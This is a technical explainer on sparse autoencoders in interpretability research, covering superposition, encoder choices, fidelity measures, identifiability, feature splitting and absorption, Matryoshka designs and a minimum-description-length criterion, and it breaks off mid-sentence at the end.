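# Choosing inductive biases that make learned features meaningful and not merely sparse

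## What sparse features are and what would make them meaningful

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for whatever the network is processing, such as a token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model or an image in a vision model. In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers still experiment on, the vector passed from layer to layer has 768 numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, and they first have to decide what the parts of such a vector are.

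### More features than neurons

The single numbers, or neurons, are the obvious parts to try. Some track one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but this seems to be rare in large language models, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading off the strength of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference stays tolerable only if few features are active at once.

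Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say that these are toy models and that it is unclear how much carries over to real networks.

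Researchers use "feature" both for a property that a network has supposedly stored and for an element that an interpretability method returns. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because the two can differ.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents three colours in a plane, an example small enough to check by hand. Red points to (1, 0), green to (−1/2, √3/2) and blue to (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A mixture of the three is represented only by the point where their weighted sum lands. Dark red, which is red at one-third strength, lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, because the green and blue together cancel two thirds of the red. The point alone therefore doesn't determine the colour. If at most two of the three may be present, salmon is ruled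 out and dark red is the only possibility left. But this restriction gives the wrong answer if the colour was salmon, and it makes white impossible to express because white needs all three.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the same bet on real activations, except that nobody supplies the arrows and training has to find them. The hope behind it is that a large body of text touches on a vast number of concepts while any one passage touches on few. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an activation x goes through two steps:

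$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder (the left-hand formula) turns the activation into a long list of strengths z, one for each feature, and the ReLU function sets every negative strength to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Those directions, the columns of W_dec, are the dictionary, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of this to make the following loss small:

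$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ. In the colour example, every mixture with 1/3 + t of red, t of green and t of blue reproduces the activation (1/3, 0) exactly, so the squared error is zero for all of them. The penalty is proportional to 1/3 + 3t, so the loss is smallest at t = 0, which is dark red.

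The L1 penalty shrinks all the strengths towards zero, including those of features that belong there. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and use a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest strengths on each input and discards the others. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one input. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 small with a dictionary of 46,080 features. Its L0 was about 69, so each vector of 768 numbers became a sum of about 69 directions on average. Gao and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 16 million features on GPT-4.

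A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as imitating what the layer does, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation. A per-layer transcoder covers one feedforward block (MLP), while a cross-layer transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines it, also learns to predict its contributions to later blocks.

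### Sparsity as one inductive bias among several

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a method that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Sparsity is the SAE's best-known inductive bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains how it helps choose between solutions. If two features are active on nearly every input, any rotation of the pair within their plane reconstructs the activations equally well, and nothing identifies one pair of axes as correct. But if only one feature tends to be active at a time, most rotations turn one active feature into two, and the sparsity penalty rules them out.

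Three other choices in the same two formulas do comparable work with less attention.

Dictionary size is one inductive bias, because choosing it limits in advance how finely an SAE's features can divide the activations. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a feature at every possible activation. That SAE would be as sparse as possible but would explain nothing.

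Using a linear decoder assumes that features are directions whose contributions add up, but some concepts do not seem to fit that assumption. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites the days of the week, which language models appear to arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture.

Requiring strengths to be non-negative means that a feature can be absent or present but never present in reverse. The colour example needs this assumption. If negative amounts were allowed, minus a third of green with minus a third of blue would also give (1/3, 0). That mixture uses only two colours, so the limit of two would no longer be enough to identify a single mixture.

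Even the method of imposing sparsity is an inductive bias. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU encoder can pick out only concepts that a flat boundary separates from the rest, whereas TopK separates concepts by angle but uses the same number of features for every input, however complex. They conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable, and compare this to an older impossibility theorem about learning separate factors without supervision. The practical effect can be very large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and all active equally often, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. The TopK version recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The other three recovered almost none, and BatchTopK closely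 matched only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter constraint, which they think leaves training less room to settle on another decomposition. They did not isolate this cause, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sparsity is a single, well-defined target.

### Four things "meaningful" can mean

People who want meaningful features want at least four different things, and they do not always say which.

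Most often, researchers want a feature that a person can describe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to whether a single concept, expressible in words, is present or absent. Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers have a language model describe them. They show it texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and it names what the strong ones share. A model then labels new texts for that concept, and the score measures how well these labels agree with the feature's actual values.

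A good description score is weaker evidence of meaning than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings the description scores were similar, especially for the larger models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features are easy to describe, that must be due to the text or the architecture. The random networks' features tended to be cruder, often firing on one particular token, but the scores did not capture this difference.

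A second requirement is that the network uses the feature. Testing this requires removing the feature from the activation, or adding more of it, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Correlation is not enough because, as Zhao notes, a classifier can read a concept off an activation even though nothing later in the network depends on it.

Another criterion is that a feature should match a real factor in the data. Elhage and colleagues give the example that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. This intuition is strong but very hard to test, because nobody has a list of the true factors in real text. Direct tests therefore need either artificial data, like that of Korznikov and colleagues, or labelled concepts that someone has decided in advance ought to be there.

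The fourth demand is reproducibility, meaning that independent training runs find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in an average of about 75% of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The 30% and the 75% don't conflict, because they come from different networks and from dictionaries that differ eightfold in size, but a single figure for "SAE stability" would mean little. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting unstable features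 hurt next-token prediction far less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features. The unstable features still received descriptions, mostly of surface patterns such as a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.

A hypothetical example shows how a feature can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a network sorts email into spam and everything else, and an SAE trained on its activations has a feature that fires on messages typed in capitals. The feature is easy to describe, it tracks a real property of the messages, and it appears in every training run of the SAE because capitals shift the activation a long way. But the later layers don't use that direction, so deleting the feature doesn't change how any message is sorted. The feature meets three of the four standards but doesn't help explain how the filter works. Another feature in the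 same dictionary fires on overdue invoices and on certain Portuguese greetings. It has no sensible description, yet deleting it lets a tenth of the spam through.

Which failure matters depends on the job. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on news headlines. For that purpose, a feature only needs to be describable and track something real, and whether the underlying language model ever used it hardly matters. For someone auditing the spam filter, whether the model used the feature matters most.

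### Measuring fidelity

How much of the original network a decomposition preserves is a separate question from whether it is meaningful. There are several measures of preservation, and they can give very different impressions of the same SAE. All of them need to be reported with L0, the number of active features, because reconstruction becomes trivial once that number approaches the number of dimensions.

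Squared error stays at the activation. Since its raw size depends on the network, researchers usually convert it into variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

Variance explained is 0 when the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 when it is a perfect copy. It weights a feature by how much it changes the activation, which can differ from how much it changes the output. In the spam filter, losing the useless capitals feature would greatly reduce variance explained. A high value also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. When Korznikov and colleagues made some of their artificial directions much rarer than others, as in real data, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions,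 almost all of them the most frequent.

The cross-entropy (CE) loss increase is how much worse the network predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. For Braun and colleagues' GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 69, the loss rose by 0.145 from an original 3.139. But CE loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. It is also an average, so improvements on some tokens can hide damage on others.

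KL divergence is stricter, because it compares the whole output distribution p of the original network with the distribution q after the swap:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the original network gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.4 and "moon" 0.1, and the reconstruction swaps the values for "sofa" and "moon". If the next word is "mat", the CE loss is unchanged, while the KL divergence is about 0.42. Braun and colleagues warn that a reconstruction can also reach nearly the same outputs through a different computation in the later layers, which neither measure would detect.

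An increase of 0.145 in loss is hard to judge without a reference point. A common measure, "loss recovered", compares it with the increase caused by replacing the activation with zeros, and reports the share of that damage avoided. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the activation damages the network so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They propose measuring pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the full training compute that the original network, or one like it trained with less compute, needed to reach the same loss as the network with the reconstruction. Their SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but GPT-4 with that SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

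Of the two figures, the compute figure makes the reconstruction look worse and is probably less misleading, but the shape of the training curve magnifies it because large increases in compute late in training reduce loss only slightly. If loss fell as compute to the power −0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only about 12% higher. The figure also has the limitations of the CE loss used to calculate it. A reconstruction that matches the loss of a much less trained model may make different mistakes, and it may fail on rare inputs that that model handles well.

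## What sparsity leaves undecided and what it gets wrong

Two decompositions can reproduce the same activations equally well and still consist of different features. The best-known result about this problem predates the use of SAEs on language models and comes from research on disentanglement. The aim there is to train a network without labels so that each number in its representation tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour in an image.

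### A proof that data alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They suppose that the world draws two or more independent factors z and then produces an observation x, such as an image, from them. Independence means that the joint density is a product:

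$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i), \qquad d > 1$$

The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with both of these properties:

$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } u$$

So the new factors f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones, yet changing any single old factor changes all the new ones. Someone who sees only x cannot tell which set produced it, because any process that makes x from z can also make x from f(z) by first undoing f. A representation that separates one set of factors mixes up the other. More data doesn't help, since both sets produce the same distribution of x.

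The proof constructs f explicitly. First, f replaces each factor by its percentile, which turns the factors into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. It then replaces each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The resulting joint distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating it leaves it unchanged. Finally, f applies any rotation that mixes all the coordinates and undoes the first two steps. The result has the same distribution as the original z, but each of its coordinates depends on every coordinate of z.

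If the factors are normal to begin with, the rotation is all that's needed. Let the brightness b and the size s of a shape be independent standard normal variables, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{b - s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{b + s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new variable has variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and their covariance is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the pair (u₁, u₂) has exactly the same distribution as (b, s). A network that outputs u₁ and u₂ loses no information and passes every statistical test that brightness and size would pass, even though nobody would call "brightness plus size" a factor.

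Locatello and colleagues think disentanglement may still be possible, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. The bias has to fit the data and single out a solution. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. In a short follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report that the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the results. A good run with bad settings could easily beat a bad run with the best settings, and they found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels, which are also the obvious way around the theorem.

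### What sparsity rules out

Rotating sparse codes can make them less sparse. A code is the list of feature strengths for one input. Suppose exactly one of two features is active at a time, with strength 1, so the only codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every code now has two active entries, so L0 has doubled from 1 to 2, and the sum of absolute strengths (L1) has risen from 1 to 1.41. A limit on L0 and an L1 penalty therefore both favour the original axes. A 90-degree rotation keeps L0 at 1, but this is harmless because it only swaps the two features and flips a sign.

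The theorem doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, so it doesn't prove that they cannot work. It assumes factors that have a density, but a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs takes a single value with high probability. The percentile step in the proof then fails, because all those zeros share one percentile and can't be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The theorem also allows the process that makes x from z to be arbitrarily complicated, while an SAE's decoder is linear. Locatello and colleagues mention a classical result for linear mixtures, which says that independent factors are recoverable if they are not normally distributed. But it covers no more factors than there are dimensions, and SAEs are used to find many times more. Determining whether SAEs can work requires results specifically about sparse, oversized dictionaries.

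### When an SAE provably finds the true features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that true features exist and ask when an SAE recovers them. In their model, each of n true features is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and the network compresses them linearly into fewer than n dimensions. The SAE has no offsets and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. They prove that as S approaches 1, the best SAE recovers every feature exactly, provided that no two feature directions form an acute angle. If the dictionary also has exactly n entries, this solution is unique up to reordering. Recovery works because, when S is close enough to 1, practically no input has more than one active feature, so the features don't interfere with each other.

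When several features are active together, an SAE can fail to recover them even at the optimum. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features point 120 degrees apart, like the red, green and blue arrows described earlier. For a colour with 0.7 of red, 0.5 of green and 0.3 of blue, the encoder measures how far the point lies along each arrow and gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3. ReLU removes the negative value, leaving only a dim red. In a milder case, two features that point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

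Real networks are far from meeting either condition of the recovery theorem. The "extreme sparsity" condition depends on how many features are active together. In the GPT-2 small SAE with 46,080 features and an L0 of about 69, the average feature is inactive on 99.85% of tokens, but about 69 features are still active at once. If the true features behave anything like the learned ones, the theorem doesn't apply. The condition on angles is just as restrictive, because an n-dimensional space has room for at most 2n directions with no acute angle between any two. For GPT-2 small the limit is 1,536 features, and superposition is supposed to allow far more.

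*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) also considers the limit where features appear one at a time, but lets the encoder and decoder differ. In that limit, the loss is zero whenever the SAE reproduces each true direction when that direction appears alone. If the dictionary has more entries than there are true features, many different dictionaries can do this, including some that contain none of the true features. In a synthetic test with four known directions, a trained dictionary reached a loss of almost zero with directions that matched none of the four.

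Training can also stall at a suboptimal solution. The smallest example has two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two dictionary features. One dictionary feature fires on both true features and always outputs (1/2, 1/2), while the other never fires. The squared error is 1/2 for each true feature, or 1 in total, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce it. A dictionary feature that represented (1, 0) perfectly and ignored (0, 1) would also have a total error of 1, so as long as the other feature never fires, the loss is the same for the clean feature and the mixed one.

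Tang and colleagues prove that a stalling point like this exists for every way an encoder can lump true features together. They don't prove how often training ends at one. Practitioners already restart dead features and point them at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Tang and colleagues found that this lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

When the true features are known, how well SAEs recover them depends heavily on how many features there are per dimension. Tang and colleagues' benchmark put 1,000 directions into 768 dimensions, with each feature absent 99% of the time. TopK and BatchTopK (which limits the number of active features across a whole batch rather than for each input) both recovered about 85% of the directions, while a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty recovered none to the required accuracy. But BatchTopK failed almost completely in Korznikov and colleagues' test,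 which put 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, but features are much easier to recover at 1.3 directions per dimension than at 32, and nobody knows which ratio is closer to a language model's.

### Whether two training runs agree

On a real network, we can still train an SAE twice and compare the results. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. They regard this as a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree can't both have found the true features.

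Comparisons between runs usually look at the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature activations, because with some dictionaries every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features. For example, suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, but also the first plus the third. Both codes are exact and have an L0 of 2, so a TopK limit does not favor either. An L1 penalty favors the second code, because with directions scaled to length 1, the strengths sum to 3 in the first code and 2.41 in the second. This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

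Older work on sparse coding supplies a condition that makes codes unique. For some small δ, every code z with k active features has to satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

where D is the dictionary. In words, any k features must be nearly at right angles to one another. Nobody can check this for a realistic dictionary, because 4,096 features with 40 active allow more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson and colleagues require it only for features that appear in the codes of actual inputs, taken two inputs at a time. They prove that if two SAEs meet this weaker condition, reconstruct accurately and combine their features in varied enough ways, then their dictionaries and codes nearly agree. The remaining disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

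On real activations the reconstruction error is far from zero, so the proof does not establish how much agreement to expect between runs. Nelson and colleagues measured it on artificial data and on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 4,096 features with 40 active. They started with an ordinary TopK SAE and added three changes one at a time. The dictionary figures below are the average cosine similarity of matched features from two runs. The code figures are the share of features active in either run that are active in both.

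| SAE in Nelson and colleagues' tests | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With a penalty on overlapping directions as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
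| With a multi-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

For the TopK SAE on Pythia, a code overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token, though their dictionaries look considerably more alike. The full set of changes solves the problem almost perfectly on artificial data, but on Pythia it gives the best reconstruction and the worst agreement of the four. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the idea that good enough reconstruction will produce stability on its own. Allowing negative strengths helped most on Pythia, but it gives up the assumption that a feature is either present or absent.

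*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes another way to make runs agree. It attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to rotate independently, and reports that aligning them improves agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also disputes the success of archetypal SAEs, which keep dictionary directions within the range of the data. Companion work by the same team attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs to starting the runs at the same point. A claim of robustness to the seed can also refer only to the training results, without showing that the features are the same. Braun and colleagues seem to make this kind of claim for their ordinary and end-to-end SAEs.

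Gerasimov and colleagues offer a less alarming reading of the disagreement between runs. When a feature fails to reappear in another run, the new dictionary often covers the same region of activation space using different axes. On artificial data where groups of true features shared a few dimensions, the SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual directions inside it. This is the rotation problem on a small scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that broad clusters of meaning persist across seeds even though often fewer than half of the individual features do, which would fit this reading. Recovering the right region may be enough to show that a network represents something about dates, but it isn't enough to support a claim that one particular feature caused an output.

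### The geometry each encoder assumes

Even if every random seed produced the same features, what those features were would still depend partly on the encoder, as Hindupur and colleagues showed.

Because ReLU features have flat boundaries, they can't isolate some concepts even in simple arrangements. If three concepts lie along one line at positions 1, 3 and 5, no ReLU feature can fire on the middle one alone, because any feature that fires on 3 also fires on 1 or 5. JumpReLU, a variant that sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero, has the same limitation. A TopK feature fires when its score is among the k largest, so its boundary depends on the other features' scores and doesn't have to be flat. But without offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK can't distinguish two concepts that differ only in magnitude.

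Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial clusters that stood in for concepts. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature fires on all of a cluster and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never got above 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k worked for all five.

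Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from learned prototypes and lets the number of active features vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on images from ten classes its best features were more specific than those of the other SAEs. They designed SpaDE around the two properties they were testing, so its success on the clusters is unsurprising. The failures of the standard encoders are more informative. SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is right for every network. But choosing the right encoder requires knowing how the network arranges its concepts, which is much of what people hoped to learn from an SAE.

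### Feature splitting

Sparsity can leave the choice of features undecided, as in the cases so far, but it can also lead to the wrong choice.

In the hypothetical spam filter, a small dictionary might have one feature for messages that ask for payment. A larger dictionary has room to replace it with separate features for invoices, appeals for donations and ransom demands, which is called feature splitting. Each new feature can have a direction that fits its messages more closely, and usually only one needs to be active, so the reconstruction improves while L0 stays the same or falls. None of the new features is wrong, but the general concept has disappeared from the dictionary because a researcher chose a larger dictionary size. The same pressure to reconstruct accurately with few active features can also produce a feature for the combination of two unrelated properties, as a calculation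 with description lengths shows.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no single SAE size is correct. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Others did roughly the same job as features already in the smaller SAE and could only replace them.

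Small dictionaries are incomplete, but using the largest one available isn't enough, because large dictionaries contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and many features decomposed into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This makes it unlikely that scaling up an ordinary SAE will yield a list of a network's basic units, though it doesn't prove that the network has none.

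### Feature absorption

Absorption is worse than splitting because the general feature still looks intact. Suppose an ordinary request for payment produces the activation (1, 0) and an overdue invoice produces (1, 1). The first number represents the request for payment, and the second represents what an invoice adds. One request in five is an invoice. The table compares the dictionary most people would want with one in which the invoice feature has absorbed part of the request feature.

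| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the request feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the invoice feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active on an ordinary request | request | request |
| Active on an invoice | request and invoice | invoice |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The absorbed dictionary reconstructs everything just as well and has a lower L0, so any pressure to lower L0 favours it. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce these codes. It computes the request feature by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 on an ordinary request and 0 on an invoice. It uses the second number as the invoice feature.

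The request feature now does not fire on a fifth of all requests for payment. Someone who reads the texts it does fire on will see only requests for payment and label it a feature for those requests. If they then use it to monitor the filter, they will miss every invoice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* and found cases like this in language models. A feature seemed to fire on words that begin with a certain letter, but did not fire on particular words that had their own features.

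The example depends on invoices always asking for payment. If some messages mentioned an invoice without asking for anything, they would produce (0, 1), and the absorbed dictionary could represent them only by subtracting a request, which is impossible because strengths can't be negative. An absorbed dictionary can represent every message only when one concept implies the other, but this is very common among human concepts.

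With an L1 penalty, absorption can also happen gradually, because each small step towards it reduces the penalty. If the invoice direction shifts from (0, 1) to (t, 1), the request feature needs a strength of only 1 − t on invoices. With directions scaled to length 1, the summed strengths on an invoice fall steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 1.41 at t = 1.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption differently. They show that if an encoder can group all dog breeds under one feature, it can also leave out one breed, say border collies, and give it a separate feature, and training can stall there. This may well happen, but the invoice example suggests that better optimisation wouldn't always prevent absorption. In that example, the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the one with separate features, so a better optimiser would find the absorbed dictionary more reliably.

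### Matryoshka SAEs

The most direct reply is to change the loss so that general features have to work without the specific ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. They put the features in a fixed order and choose several dictionary sizes M. For each size m, the first m features must reconstruct the activation on their own:

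$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity term}$$

With sizes 1 and 2 in the invoice example, the request feature comes first. In the dictionary with separate features, the request feature alone reconstructs ordinary requests exactly and leaves a squared error of 1 on invoices, which averages 0.2 over all requests. In the absorbed dictionary, the request feature does not fire on invoices, so the squared error there is 2 and the average is 0.4. Both full dictionaries have zero error. Separate features now have the lower loss, unless the sparsity term outweighs the 0.2 difference.

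The drawback is that the early features have to reconstruct inputs both on their own and as part of the full dictionary. In the same example, ignoring the sparsity term, tilting the request direction about 7 degrees towards invoices (and keeping the other direction at right angles to it) lowers the total loss from 0.2 to about 0.175, because the request feature alone then reconstructs invoices slightly better. But the full dictionary now leaves a squared error of about 0.015 on each ordinary request, where an ordinary SAE would leave none. The request feature also now contains a trace of "invoice", a kind of mixing that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call feature hedging. In their tests on the language model Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption and better concept detection and erasure, and they describe the loss in reconstruction as minor.

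A sparse autoencoder may reduce absorption without learning a real hierarchy of concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested for such hierarchies on three image networks: CLIP, DINOv2 and the image side of Gemma 4. They linked two features as parent and child if the parent was usually active whenever the child was. Then they checked whether the parent was more general than the child, whether its activation was at least as strong as the child's, whether an active parent usually came with an active child, and whether the two activations rose together.

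Even the ordinary TopK SAE did fairly well on meaning. On CLIP, about a third of its features fitted into a hierarchy whose children resembled one another and were more specific than their parents. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka design had more consistent activations, but only around two of the roughly 1,000 features in its hierarchy were below the second level. Its parents were more general than their children about as often as expected by chance. Another Matryoshka design, which nests limits on the number of active features instead of dictionary sizes, had a much deeper hierarchy, with 1,147 of its 3,341 features below the second level. An SAE with the hierarchy built into its architecture ensured that parents and children fired together, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

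Both Matryoshka designs reduced the kind of absorption in which the parent becomes inactive, but remained susceptible to what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, where parent and child are both active but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. The gradual effect of the L1 penalty would produce this pattern but can't fully explain it, because the TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed it too.

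Some odd groupings may accurately reflect how the network represents things. In CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, one feature for "pool" had both swimming pools and billiard tables beneath it. CLIP probably does place the two close together, because captions use the same word for both.

The study covers only images, so language models may behave differently. It also judges generality by how similar the network's representations of a feature's images are, not by asking people, and its method of linking features excludes the worst cases of absorption before scoring. Still, the ranking of the SAEs stayed much the same when Grandien and colleagues varied the threshold for linking features. They suggest that an SAE with more active features and consistent parents might be more useful than a sparser one. In the invoice example, that would mean choosing a dictionary with an L0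 of 1.2 over one with an L0 of 1.0 and the same reconstruction error. No method that ranks dictionaries only by sparsity and reconstruction would make that choice.

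## Choosing the features that give the shortest description

L0 counts the active features but ignores the size of the dictionary they come from. Naming one feature out of 16 takes 4 bits, and naming one out of 16 million takes about 24, yet each adds 1 to L0. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes counting bits instead of active features. It chooses the SAE by the minimum description length (MDL) principle, that the shortest adequate description is best, and calls the result an MDL-SAE.

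### An SAE as a message

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a network's activations to a receiver who will accept small errors. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once, followed by a code for each activation. The receiver runs each code through the decoder and gets an approximate copy of the activation. The total length of this two-part code is the length of the decoder plus the length of all the codes. Among the SAEs whose error stays below a tolerance ε, the MDL-SAE is the one with the shortest total:

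$$\mathrm{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min_{\text{SAE}} \mathrm{DL}(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Loss}(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

The loss can be the squared error on the activations or the network's CE loss when the reconstruction replaces them. Either way, the researcher first sets a maximum acceptable loss, then uses description length to rank only the SAEs that meet it. Ayonrinde and colleagues also assume that the sender transmits so many activations that the decoder adds a negligible amount to the description length per activation, so they count only the codes.

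If L0 features out of D are active on average and each strength takes B bits, the cost per activation is at most

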